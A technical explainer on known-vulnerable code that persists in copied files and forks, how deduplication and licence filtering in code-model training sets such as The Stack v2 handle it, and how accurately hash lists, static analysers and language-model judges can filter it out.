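JavaScript made up only about 5% of the original files but 24% of the copies, largely because npm puts downloaded packages in a folder called `node_modules`, which some developers commit along with their own code. About two thirds of the copied JavaScript files came from package managers. If these projects also declare the dependency, a scanner could still warn their developers.

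The share of copies that projects fixed also depended on the project's main language. It was 35% for Rust, 17% for Go, 9% for Python, 4% for C and C++, and 1.6% for JavaScript. The high rates for Rust and Go affect few files, and Go files account for fewer than 2,000 of the three million copies.

When projects did fix a copy, they took 459 days on average, counted from the upstream fix or from the copying, whichever came later. Half of the fixes took less than 80 days, and a quarter took more than 560. About 15% came within a day.

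The 2,021 projects with at least 100 stars were much slower, although the researchers had expected popular projects to be faster. Half of their fixes took more than three years. This may reflect how long the projects stayed active rather than careless maintenance. The median project in the full dataset was active for a single month, so if it fixed a flaw at all, it probably did so quickly, while a project that runs for seven years has time to fix a flaw in its fifth. Larger, longer-lived projects were more likely to fix their copies eventually, although even they left most of them unfixed.

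A Kaplan-Meier curve that included the copies nobody fixed would probably never fall to one half, so there would be no median time to fix.

### Errors in both directions

The method can go wrong in several ways, which are easiest to see with invented copies of larderlist's `search.py`. The flaw entered that file in March 2019.

| What happened to the copy | How the 2023 method counts it | Is it flawed? |
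|---|---|---|
| Copied in 2021, never changed | Not fixed | Yes |
| Copied in 2021, replaced by the fixed file in 2023 | Fixed | No |
| Copied in 2021, query later repaired by hand | Unknown | No |
| Copied in 2018, never changed | Not fixed | No |
| Copied in 2021 with one variable renamed | Not found | Yes |
| Only `find_items` pasted into another file | Not found | Yes |

The 2018 copy is on the bad list because CVEfixes does not record when a flaw was introduced, so the researchers had to treat every version before the fix as vulnerable. They acknowledge that this leads to overcounting. The overcounting could be serious for some files. Leaving npm aside, the most copied vulnerability was in Fat Free CRM, a customer relations program, with 87,808 copies, a surprising number for such specialised software. This may be because an early version of the file was identical to a standard template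 that thousands of unrelated projects also started from.

Work by He and colleagues, who also match blobs by hash, provides some support for this. They classified 28.9% of their apparent copies as generated files, common defaults or coincidences.

Most of the projects are also tiny. Of those on GitHub, 83% had no stars, and the median project had seven commits. Many are probably exercises or abandoned experiments that nobody runs, and others may never call the vulnerable function, as with dependencies. The number of people at risk is therefore much smaller than one would expect from three million copies. But the files are still public, so anyone who collects code, including for a training set, may pick them up.

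The count is too low in other ways. It misses edited and partial copies, and it covers only 3,615 of the more than 200,000 vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database at the time. It also merges ordinary forks with their source before counting, so unpatched forks would add to the three million.

He et al. report a repair rate for copied vulnerabilities of between 47% and 84%, far higher than the 3.3% in the 2023 study. The 47% figure counts a copy as repaired only if the exact fixed file appears later in the same project, which is almost the same test the 2023 study used. The 84% figure counts any copy that somebody later edited, whether or not the edit removed the flaw.

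The gap between 3.3% and 47% probably arises because the studies looked at different copies. He and colleagues searched only for the versions that the fixes directly replaced, and found 17,314 commits that had copied one. A project with such a recent version was probably still keeping up with the original. Reid, Rahkema and Walden also searched for all the older versions, which adds copies that nobody has touched for years. The 3.3% therefore reasonably describes copies across public repositories, while He and colleagues' range better describes copies that were fairly recent when the fix came out.

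Even for those, the median delay before repair was 640 days. Vendored libraries were less likely to receive the exact fix (44%) than copies in projects that regularly synchronise with their source (71%). By contrast, the maintainers of GDAL, a library for geographic data, updated their copy of the image library LibTIFF three days after a security fix, but the update then took at least 61 days to reach the projects that depend on GDAL.

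### Finding copies that somebody has edited

Researchers who study copied code distinguish four types of *clone*. A Type-1 clone differs from the original only in spacing and comments. A Type-2 clone also has different names, constants or data types, and a Type-3 clone has added, removed or altered statements. A Type-4 clone does the same thing with different code. Comparing blob hashes finds only identical files, so it misses even Type-1 clones.

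Tools that compare individual functions can do better. VUDDY, which Kim and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the names and types in a function with standard placeholders, removes spacing and comments, and hashes the result. It would still match a copy of `find_items` with a renamed variable, but not one with an added line of code.

Later tools tolerate larger edits. *VGRAPH* (Bowman and Huang, 2020) compares relationships between program elements instead of the text. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (2025) follows only the variables involved in the flaw, so changes elsewhere in the function matter less. It cites an older case in which 42 systems had reused the code behind a single CVE. Of these, 28 contained the flaw, and 20 of those cases were previously unreported.

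Tolerance creates a new problem, because a security fix is usually a small edit too. The font library FreeType once contained this check, here with shortened names:

start + 8 × count > size

The fix changed part of it to:

count > (size − start) / 8

The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in C a large enough count makes 8 × count exceed the largest number the variable can hold. The result then wraps round to a small number, and the check misses the oversized count. A tool that looks only for similar code would match both versions, although only the first is dangerous.

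In *VulCoCo*, Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025) use three steps to look for copied functions that still have a known flaw. First, they use a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions get similar numbers, and select functions close to a known vulnerable one. Next, they discard any candidate that is closer to the fixed version than to the flawed one. Finally, they give another model the flawed function, the fixed function and the candidate, and ask whether the candidate still has the flaw.

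VulCoCo, a tool for detecting copied vulnerable code, found a vulnerable function in radare2, a program for analysing software. The function came from the `file` utility, and earlier tools missed it because the radare2 developers had renamed it and changed its formatting. In real projects, VulCoCo found more than seven times as many vulnerable clones as FIRE, an earlier detector. It also did better on a benchmark of 1,000 artificial clones, but that result is weaker evidence because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote most of the harder clones and judged the candidates.

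No one has run such a tool on all public code, so the total number of edited copies is unknown. VUDDY was tested on 25,253 C and C++ projects, a tiny fraction of World of Code, and Reid, Rahkema and Walden knew of no function-level method that could handle all of it.

### Forks

Forks are easier to check than edited copies because they keep their commit history. If a fork's history includes the commit that introduced a flaw but not the commit that fixed it, the fork probably still has the flaw. PANDA, a tool for analysing running programs, started as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and inherited a serious vulnerability from it. QEMU's developers fixed the vulnerability, but the fix never reached PANDA. This didn't appear in the usual databases because they covered only QEMU's own repository.

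Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, applied this reasoning to the whole Software Heritage archive. They marked every descendant of a commit that introduced a flaw as vulnerable, unless it also descended from the fix. They began with 7,162 repositories and found 2.2 million forks with at least one presumably vulnerable commit of their own. In 1.7 million forks, the latest version of at least one branch still appeared to lack a fix.

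That number is probably too high. Developers can copy a fix into a fork as a new commit (a *cherry-pick*), and the global search detects this only if the commit message mentions it. The researchers examined severe vulnerabilities that the search flagged in popular, recently active forks, and estimate that only 41% are real. With a better test for cherry-picks, which they have not yet run on the whole archive, the share rises to 69%. Nobody has checked the abandoned forks, where an unrecorded cherry-pick is less likely.

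As with copied files, most of these forks have few users. Only 1,364 of the 1.7 million had more than 100 stars and more than ten forks of their own.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, selected 3,820 active forks from 5.8 million forks of popular projects. Each had at least ten stars and at least 100 commits of its own. Among 33,767 commits, the median time from writing to adoption by the last fork that took the commit was just over three days, and 10% took more than 50 days. Waiting for forks to pull in the change accounted for 73% of the total delay. These times exclude changes that forks never adopted.

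Zhu and colleagues also reviewed 153 cases in which one repository in a fork family had a security-related change that seemed to be missing from another, and confirmed 83 as potential vulnerabilities. Even a popular fork can lose its maintainers. The fork tokio-tar, a Rust library for reading archive files, was the most widely used member of its family when a serious flaw became public in 2025. Nobody was left to patch it, so its users had to move to another fork.

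Android shows that fixes can be slow to reach a fork even when a large company maintains it. Google builds Android's kernels from Linux and adds its own changes. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how long Linux security fixes took to reach Google's standard kernel branches. The median was 21.5 days for the 201 cases in which the fix had arrived, but at least 71.4 days when they included cases in which it had not. For Google's Pixel phones, the median time from the Linux fix to the first fixed firmware was 181 days, based on only eight cases.

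### When somebody offers the fix

Many maintainers of copies and forks leave the flaw in place after researchers tell them about it, so not knowing can't be the only reason the code stays vulnerable. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus sent a patch to 82 active projects with the flawed libpng file. Within two weeks, seven projects had accepted the patch and one had updated libpng. Two replied that they would keep the vulnerable code, and the other 72 did not answer.

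Bui and colleagues offered 400 fixes to 284 projects, chosen partly for being active and willing to accept outside contributions. Maintainers had merged 75 by June 2025, and the work led to 15 new CVEs. Popular projects that published a security contact responded best. When Reid, Rahkema and Walden wrote to such projects, two thirds replied, and half had fixed the flaw a month later. But only 1.7% of all the projects in their data had published a security policy.

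Lefeuvre and colleagues reported 127 apparent vulnerabilities in forks. Maintainers replied about only 13 of them and confirmed nine. The maintainers of Sony's Linux kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days. Most of the others who replied agreed that their fork was vulnerable but said they lacked the people to fix it.

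## Known-vulnerable files in training sets

The number of unpatched copies and forks in a code model's training data depends on how its developers select files, and few developers have fully described their selection process. The best-documented large collection of training files is The Stack v2. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built it to train StarCoder2. Nvidia and JetBrains have also trained models on versions of The Stack, as the education company DeepLearning.AI notes in *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

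### How BigCode selected the files

Lozhkov and colleagues used the 6 September 2023 version of the Software Heritage archive. When several repositories had identical contents, they kept one.

BigCode next filtered the files by licence. Only about 3% of the repositories had a licence on record. For the rest, a program called ScanCode searched files with names like LICENSE or README and applied any licence it found to the surrounding source files. BigCode kept files with *permissive* licences, which allow almost any reuse, and files with no licence. It dropped commercially licensed code and *copyleft* code, whose licences require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. The Linux kernel is copyleft, so this step should have removed it, including any known-vulnerable versions of its files.

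But if somebody copies a kernel file into a repository without a licence, the copy counts as unlicensed and stays in the dataset. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced files that had appeared in several projects to the project that committed them first. In a smaller, heavily deduplicated version of the dataset, 62% of these files came from a different project than the one listed. About 286,000 came from projects with restrictive licences, although the dataset lists them as permissive or unlicensed. The repository name attached to a file is therefore a poor guide to where the file came from and which security fixes apply to it.

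Further filters removed files that looked automatically generated, consisted mostly of data or had extremely long lines. BigCode also masked personal data, deleted answers to common benchmarks and honoured developers' requests to leave out their code. A virus scanner removed another 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total. But it looks for code written to do harm, so larderlist's `search.py` would pass because its flaw is accidental. None of the listed steps checks for vulnerabilities.

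### Why a flawed file and its fix count as duplicates

Deduplication removes many vulnerable files, although BigCode did it for other reasons. BigCode's developers found that code models performed better after deduplication cut their training data by about half.

Exact deduplication compares hashes. Larderlist's flawed and fixed files have different hashes, so one copy of each would remain. Near deduplication also merges files that are merely similar, by a method that *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023) explains. A program splits each file into *shingles*, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words (five words long, in The Stack v2). The *Jaccard similarity* of files A and B is the number of different shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

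J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

BigCode set the threshold for near-duplicates at 0.7.

A real fix that Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, print as an example is small enough to work through by hand. It repaired a flaw in MiniUPnP, a networking program, that allowed attackers to crash it. The fix changed one line of a function that copies network addresses:

```c
if(dest != src)                   // before
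if(dest != src && src != NULL)    // after
```

Leaving out punctuation, the fix adds two words, `src` and `NULL`. The four shingles that ran across that point disappear, and six new ones replace them. If the flawed file has n different shingles, the two versions share n − 4 out of a total of n + 6:

J = (n − 4) / (n + 6)

The function alone has 13 shingles, so its two versions have a similarity of 0.47. But BigCode compares whole files. With the same fix, a file with 28 shingles, or about 32 words, passes the threshold, and one with 1,000 shingles reaches 0.99. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) reports a stricter threshold of 0.85 for another code model, which a file with 61 shingles would pass. A fix would have to replace more than 170 consecutive words for BigCode to treat two versions of a 1,000-shingle file as different.

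Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of files would take far too long, so the program works with short summaries. It hashes all the shingles in a file, keeps the smallest value, and repeats this with 256 different hash functions. For any one function, the chance that two files have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. The program then divides the values into b bands of r values each, and pairs up files that agree on at least one complete band. The chance of this is:

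P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

*UltraData-Code* (2026), which documents a recent training dataset, specifies 17 bands of 15 values. If one matching band is enough, two files with a similarity of 0.99 are practically certain to be matched. The chance is 98% at a similarity of 0.9 and only 8% at 0.7. The method is therefore most reliable when two files differ by a small fix.

The last step groups the pairs. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into the same group, even if the similarity between A and C is below the threshold. BigCode at first double-checked the similarities within each group, but its models did better without the check. Unpatched copies from different years can therefore link a very old version of a file to the current one, and only one file from the group stays in the dataset.

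### Which version survives

BigCode keeps the file from the repository with the most stars and forks, and uses the latest commit date only to break ties. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) reports that BigCode's program ranks files by licence before stars. The ranking does not take security into account.

The rule should still favour the fixed file in many cases, because an original project usually has more stars than the repositories that copied from it, and its latest snapshot includes its fixes. But the rule can also favour the flawed file, as some invented examples involving larderlist show.

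| Situation | Version of `search.py` that stays |
|---|---|
| Larderlist has the fix and 900 stars, and all the unpatched copies are in less popular repositories | Fixed |
| Larderlist has the fix and 900 stars, but a menu application with 4,000 stars has an unpatched copy | Flawed |
| Larderlist has the most stars, but the archive last visited it before the fix | Flawed |
| Larderlist has a copyleft licence, so only unpatched copies in repositories without a licence remain | Flawed |

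The popular menu application is a realistic case, since popular projects were especially slow to fix copied flaws.

Deduplication might leave only one copy of the flawed libpng file found in 63,441 projects, but if it keeps that copy, it removes the fixed file from the dataset. Unrelated files that share an insecure pattern all stay, because they aren't similar enough to count as duplicates. Deduplication therefore reduces a model's exposure to known-vulnerable versions much more than its exposure to insecure patterns.

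*Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug made The Stack v2's deduplication discard more files than intended.

### Searching for files that somebody later fixed

The Stack v2 identifies files by their git hashes, so Jahanshahi and Mockus could look them up in World of Code, the same index that researchers used to count orphan vulnerabilities. For each file, they searched public repositories for commits that replaced it with a newer version. Since the dataset takes only the latest commit from each repository, a file with a newer version is usually one that some project kept after a different project had updated it. It can also come from a repository that changed after the archive's last visit.

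They then searched the commit messages, counting a commit as a bug fix if its message had a word such as "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch", "error" or "problem", and as a fix for a known vulnerability if it had a CVE number. They assumed that a blob had the flaw if any such commit, in any repository, had changed it.

Most of the counts come from a 1/128 sample of the data, selected by hash, which makes the sample effectively random. The study compared a larger version of the dataset with a smaller one, which has fewer programming languages and went through more filtering.

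| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 582,933,549 | 87,175,702 |
| Files with a newer version somewhere | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of updated files that a fix had changed | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of those fixed files where the fix named a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% |

(The two figures of 17.3% match by coincidence.) Many of the newer versions had existed for years, as the median date of the commits that updated a file was June 2020, more than three years before BigCode's version of the archive.

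The keyword search is rough, since it counts a commit with a message like "add error page" as a fix. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the commits by hand, three were not clearly bug fixes. With so few checked, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 36%.

Another problem is that the shares of fixed files come from a sample of commits instead of files, which skews them towards widely copied files. A file that 50 projects later changed has 50 chances to enter the sample, compared with one for a file that a single project changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest multiplying the sample counts by 128 to get totals, but for the larger set this would give 649 million updated files, more than the set contains.

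For known vulnerabilities in the smaller set, they searched everything and did not need a sample. They found 19,944 files that somebody had later changed in a commit that named a CVE. There were 11,907 such commits, and they named 6,947 different CVEs. (Multiplying the sample by 128 would have given almost 97,000 files, nearly five times too many.)

### Two files in ten thousand

The 19,944 files are about 0.02% of the 87,175,702 in the smaller set, or one in 4,400. That is more than twice the share of files that BigCode's virus scanner removed.

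The share of known-vulnerable files is more trustworthy than the count, because the audit seems to have covered only part of the dataset. Jahanshahi and Mockus quote a description of The Stack v2 as having more than three billion files, but their larger set has 583 million. The smaller set should lie within the larger one, but they found an overlap of only 26%. The smaller set also looks incomplete, because it has 87 million files and is supposed to include both JavaScript and Python. Lozhkov and colleagues list 67 million JavaScript files and 56 million Python files in their full training data. If the files in the audit are typical, the full number of known-vulnerable files is several times higher, but the share stays the same.

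Even the share may be too low, because many security fixes do not name a CVE. When a maintainer writes the commit message, the CVE number may not exist yet or may still be confidential.

The search also seems to catch only the version that a fix directly replaced. Suppose that larderlist's maintainers had reworded a comment in `search.py` in 2022, a few months before they fixed the flaw. A copy from 2021 would have the flaw too, but the search would probably miss it, because the commit that replaced that version changed only the comment and didn't mention a CVE. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that one update may not lead to the latest version and that the process may need repeating. The study of three million copied files has the opposite problem, because it counted all earlier versions, including any that didn't have the flaw.

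About 58% of the files in the larger set and 53% in the smaller one had no older or newer version in World of Code. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone uses this code and that its quality is low, but they have not tested this. If such a file has a vulnerability, probably nobody has looked for it, and there is no fixed version to match it to.

On the other hand, some of the 19,944 files were probably never vulnerable, because a commit that names a CVE may also change unrelated files. In the sample from the smaller set, 83 commits that named a CVE changed 756 files in the sample, or about nine each, compared with an average of under three for all commits in the sample. Security fixes are usually small, so some of these commits were probably bulk updates, such as replacing an entire copied library.

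The smaller set also includes documentation and configuration files. If a developer raises the version number of a dependency and writes "fixes CVE-2023-1234", the only file that changes may be a list of package names. The old list led people to install a vulnerable package, but a model can't learn the flawed code from it.

It is hard to say which errors are larger. The missed fixes and older versions could easily outweigh the unrelated files, but even a share ten times higher would be only 0.2%. So few files are unlikely to affect most of the code a model writes, though they might affect its output when a programmer asks for code very similar to one of them.

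Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing outdated files with their newer versions instead of deleting them. This could be automated and would keep the amount of training data about the same, but it could occasionally introduce new bugs. They concede that they had no direct evidence that flaws in training data make a model's output less secure.

### What developers disclose about security filtering

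In its 2023 account of deduplication, BigCode listed vulnerabilities among the things that developers still needed to filter for. Hugging Face released the successor to BigCode's dataset, The Stack v3, in 2026, with code from 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025. In the documentation, Hugging Face lists filters for licences, duplicates, low-quality files and personal data, but none for vulnerabilities, and does not mention the virus scan from version 2. It warns that the dataset may contain malicious code and that code models may generate insecure code.

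Some changes in version 3 affect vulnerable files anyway. The crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which probably excluded most unpatched forks. The rule does not affect ordinary copies, because they are not marked as forks. The deduplication program now verifies that files are similar before it merges them. If stars, forks and licence don't determine which file to keep, it keeps the one from the oldest repository. This favours original projects over later copies but gives no preference to recently updated files.

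Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* also offers the full corpus from before near deduplication. It includes a group number for each set of near-duplicates, the modification time of each file and a label for files that look vendored. Developers could use these to apply their own rule, such as keeping the newest file in each group or looking for a fixed version before choosing.

*UltraData-Code* ranks the near-duplicates in each group by stars, repository age and length, and keeps half of them rather than just one. If a group had one fixed file and nine slightly different flawed copies, five files would stay, and at least four of them would be flawed. This rule makes the fixed file more likely to survive than keeping only one file would, but it also keeps several copies of the flaw.

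The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) traces insecure output mainly to pretraining data. It recommends making security a primary objective of pretraining, partly by filtering out vulnerable patterns, but this recommendation does not show how many developers follow it.

Outsiders cannot check many models' training sets for known-vulnerable files. In 2024 Lozhkov and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose how they built their models, and that the developers of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder had released their models but not the training data. Companies may well filter for security without publishing details, but an audit like the one of The Stack v2 needs at least a list of file hashes.

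Damie and colleagues suggest that developers could publish a security score with their other benchmark results. In their test, they gave 14 models the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function and asked them to choose one, using 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. When the question didn't mention security, the share of safe choices ranged from 48%, slightly worse than guessing, to 88%. Such a score would be easy to publish but would reveal little about filtering, because a model may have been trained on the public fixes, and recognising the safer of two functions is easier than writing a safe one.

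## How filters find vulnerable code, and which copies they miss

Developers have no established method for removing vulnerable code from a training set. Software suppliers increasingly publish a list of the components in their products, but *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* notes that there is no comparable standard for checking training sets for known weaknesses. Each developer therefore has to choose a filter, and filters differ greatly in what they catch, what they delete by mistake and what they cost to run on a hundred million files.

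Three measures describe a filter's accuracy. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable code that the filter flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-vulnerable code that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged code that is vulnerable.

### Looking up hashes

The filter that takes the least effort is a list of hashes of known-vulnerable files. A developer can build it from every version that came before a fix, like the "bad" list in the study of three million copied files. Reid and colleagues point out that the same version can occur both before and after a fix, perhaps because the fix caused other problems and the maintainers undid it, so those hashes need a closer look. A developer who also knows when the flaw entered the file can leave out the harmless earlier versions.

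The filter then deletes every file whose hash is on the list. It works for any programming language, and for The Stack v2 it doesn't have to read the files, because the dataset already identifies them by hash. A git hash is 20 bytes, so a list of a million would need only 20 megabytes. Building the list takes almost all the effort.

A matched file is identical to one on the list, so any mistakes come from the list itself. The list's main weakness is that it's short. The original CVEfixes dataset covered 5,365 CVEs, a small fraction of those in the National Vulnerability Database. Many of the others concern commercial software with no public code, but some must be open-source flaws that nobody has linked to their fixes.

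### A thousand copies of one file

Suppose that 1,000 projects copied larderlist's `search.py` while it had the SQL injection flaw, and then treated it as the average project treated its copies in the study by Reid and colleagues. A complete list of the flawed versions would have these effects:

| What happened to the copy | Copies | On the hash list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changed | 944 | Yes | Deleted |
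| Replaced by the fixed file | 33 | No | Kept, and safe |
| Edited in some other way | 23 | No | Kept, and possibly flawed |

If larderlist went through 12 versions of the file between the flaw and the fix, 12 hashes are enough to delete all 944 unchanged copies, along with identical files in every fork. Even if all 23 edited copies still have the flaw, the filter removes 944 of 967 flawed copies, or about 98%.

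But the 23 is a minimum, because the study could find only copies that began as exact ones. If a programmer renamed a variable before the first commit, or pasted only `find_items` into another file, the copy isn't among the 1,000. The filter misses these copies too, and nobody knows how many there are, so the 98% doesn't account for them.

An incomplete list also misses many more copies. If the developer lists only the version that the fix directly replaced, and 300 of the 944 projects copied that version, the other 644 flawed copies remain. Even a complete list of larderlist's files would miss the thousands of unrelated files whose authors built SQL queries in the same insecure way.

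The hash filter should run before deduplication. If deduplication runs first, it may reduce larderlist's own file and all its copies to a single flawed file, which the filter then deletes, leaving no version of `search.py` in the training set. With the filter first, the file that deduplication keeps will be larderlist's fixed file, one of the 33 fixed copies or one of the 23 edited ones.

### Matching edited copies

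To catch edited copies, a filter can look for files that resemble a known-vulnerable one, using the same shingles as deduplication, but the fixed file resembles it too. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) examined 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions and marked the statements that an attacker could exploit, such as a memory copy with no size limit. In 113 of the functions, the fix left all of these statements unchanged, and 58 fixes only added code, typically a check before the dangerous statement. A filter that deletes everything similar to the flawed function would therefore delete most of the repaired versions too.

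A better rule, like the one in VulCoCo, is to delete a candidate only if it is closer to the flawed version than to the fixed one. This comparison has to be precise. Suppose the flawed file has 1,000 shingles, the fix removes 4 of them and adds 6, and a copy of the flawed file has an added, unrelated function with 60 new shingles. The copy's Jaccard similarity is 1,000/1,060, or 0.943, to the flawed file and 996/1,066, or 0.934, to the fixed one. With the 256-value summaries that BigCode used for deduplication, only two or three values on average would show which version is closer, and about one time in ten none would. The filter can use the summaries to find candidates with little computation, but it then has to compare the full files.

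The rule can still delete safe code. If a programmer repaired the query by hand in an unusual way, the copy may remain more similar to the flawed file than to the fixed one. The rule can also miss a vulnerable function pasted into a long file, because one function hardly affects the similarity of the whole file. Finding it requires splitting every file into functions first, which takes a parser for each language and many more comparisons.

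### Static analysers

A static analyser needs no list of known files, so it could in principle flag copies of flawed code, even edited ones, and independently written code with the same insecure pattern. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three widely used analysers on about 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They counted a version as flagged if the analyser gave at least one relevant warning in the files the fix changed.

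| Analyser | Vulnerable versions flagged (recall) | Fixed versions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

Half of the versions were vulnerable, so flagging at random would give a precision of 50%. Only the 2024 release of Infer did clearly better, and it missed nine out of ten vulnerable versions. Newer CodeQL releases found more vulnerable versions than older ones, mainly because they gave more warnings overall.

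This is a hard test, because a vulnerable file and its fixed version are nearly the same. A warning about a line the fix didn't change appears in both versions, and it may be correct. One general-purpose Semgrep rule produced 63% of that tool's findings. The results show that these analysers can't tell a flawed version from its fix, but they don't show how well the analysers recognise insecure patterns.

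Tests on AI-generated code are more encouraging. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared analysers with human judgements of generated programs, 39% of which were vulnerable. CodeQL was right about 67% of the programs it flagged but missed 66% of the vulnerable ones. Semgrep was right about 52% of the programs it flagged and missed 46% of the vulnerable ones. Both did better than flagging programs at random, which would be right about 39% of the time.

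The choice of scanner also affects which programs a filter removes. In *SecDrift* (2026), which tested generated Python code, Bandit flagged 515 programs, all but one for the weakness that the task was designed to provoke. Semgrep flagged 363 of those programs and no others. If these programs were in a training set, a Semgrep filter would keep 152 that a Bandit filter would delete. *SecDrift* also warns that a flag doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

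Precision drops sharply when analysers search whole projects. *QLCoder* (2025) ran CodeQL on 130 known vulnerabilities and measured 20% recall and 5.5% average precision. Pinzger and colleagues cite an even lower precision from *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025). CodeQL was the best of the five analysers in that study and detected 31 of 112 memory-safety bugs, but only 0.24% of its reports matched a known bug. Some of the other reports may have been about real, unrecorded bugs.

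Running an analyser on a training set is also difficult. Infer needs the project to be compiled, which is often impossible with files collected from millions of repositories. CodeQL can work without a full build, but Tang and colleagues found that two of its slower queries could use up a 12-hour time limit. Semgrep needs only the source files, which makes it the most practical of the three. But 79% of its runs had parsing errors or timeouts, even though every run reported success. So when Semgrep gives no warnings for a file, it may have failed to analyse the whole file.

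### Language models as judges

A language model can read code that an analyser's rules don't cover. Pinzger and colleagues built a system in which one AI agent reads a function and lists suspicious statements, and another searches the repository for evidence to confirm or reject each one. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the system flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions but also 54% of the fixed versions. It flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one in only 42% of the pairs. With Qwen 3.8, a much smaller model, the system flagged 42% of the vulnerable functions and 23% of the fixed versions.

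Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) offer an explanation for such results in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They tested 68 models on vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, showing them one function at a time. Of these models, 64 gave the same answer for both versions of a function more often than chance would predict. The answers seem to depend mostly on the code that both versions share. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got both right in 11%. These models saw only the function, and some flaws can't be recognised without the surrounding program. However, Opus 5.5 had access to the repository and still flagged more than half of the fixed functions.

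Cichoń and Dmitruk also show that a common score can hide this problem. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half of the test functions are vulnerable, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.67, the highest of the seven leading models in the main comparison. A developer who chose a filter by F1 could delete nearly the whole training set.

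The models may contain more useful information than their answers suggest. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 67 open models. The classifiers typically ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs of similar length, but they mostly detected the kind of code that fixes add and did little better than chance when a fix had removed code.

Speed is another obstacle. The most accurate setting with Opus 5.5 took about 140 seconds per function. If each of the 87 million files in the smaller version of The Stack v2 contained just one function, checking them one at a time would take about 390 years, or almost five months with 1,000 checks running at once. A developer could more realistically use such a model to check only the files that a faster filter has flagged.

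### Why a precise detector can delete mostly good code

Some detectors look much better than these. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports a precision of 90.4%, an F1 of 0.873 and a false positive rate of 9.7% for its own specialised model. Those figures imply that recall was about 84% and that roughly half of the functions in the test were vulnerable.

Real code contains far fewer vulnerable functions. In PrimeVul, a dataset that many detection studies use, about 3% of functions are vulnerable (6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign, according to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026)). The share is probably even lower in public code generally, because such datasets come from commits that fixed security flaws.

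Precision depends on this share. If p is the share of code that is vulnerable, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

In a set of 100,000 functions, 3,000 of them vulnerable, the specialised model would flag 84% of the vulnerable functions, or about 2,500. It would also flag 9.7% of the 97,000 good functions, or about 9,400. Its precision is now 21%, so about four out of five functions it deletes are good, even though the detector hasn't changed.

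The same calculation for other detectors gives these approximate results:

| Detector | Vulnerable functions deleted, of 3,000 | Good functions deleted, of 97,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 2,500 | 9,400 | 21% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 300 | 5,000 | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 in SBVUL | 2,800 | 52,400 | 5% |
| Semgrep | 1,400 | 46,500 | 3% |
| Deleting half at random | 1,500 | 48,500 | 3% |

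The figures for Infer, Opus 5.5 and Semgrep may be too pessimistic. Their false positive rates come from fixed versions of vulnerable code, which are harder to recognise as safe than ordinary functions, and the rates for Infer and Semgrep apply to groups of changed files, not single functions. But tests with more ordinary code also give poor results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) added benign functions from version histories to its test. One detector had a recall of 70%, a false positive rate of 35% and a precision of 29%. If 3% of functions were vulnerable, its precision would be about 6%. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested two models on nine datasets and concluded that the rarity of vulnerable code is a central reason why trained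 detectors perform unevenly.

The detectors do far worse if the aim is to remove only known-vulnerable files. Jahanshahi and Mockus found about one such file in 4,400. If the specialised model had the same error rates on whole files, it would delete about 500 other files for each known-vulnerable file it deleted. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.02% for half of its deletions to be correct. None of these detectors is close to that accurate, though a hash list plausibly can be.

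Low precision matters less for a training set than for a security team, because nobody has to read the false alarms. BigCode's models improved after deduplication removed about half of the data, so losing another 12% might do little harm. The kind of good code lost matters more than the amount. Detectors tend to flag risky operations such as database queries and memory copying, so they would probably delete many safe examples of these too. The model would then have less code to learn from for the tasks where safety matters most.

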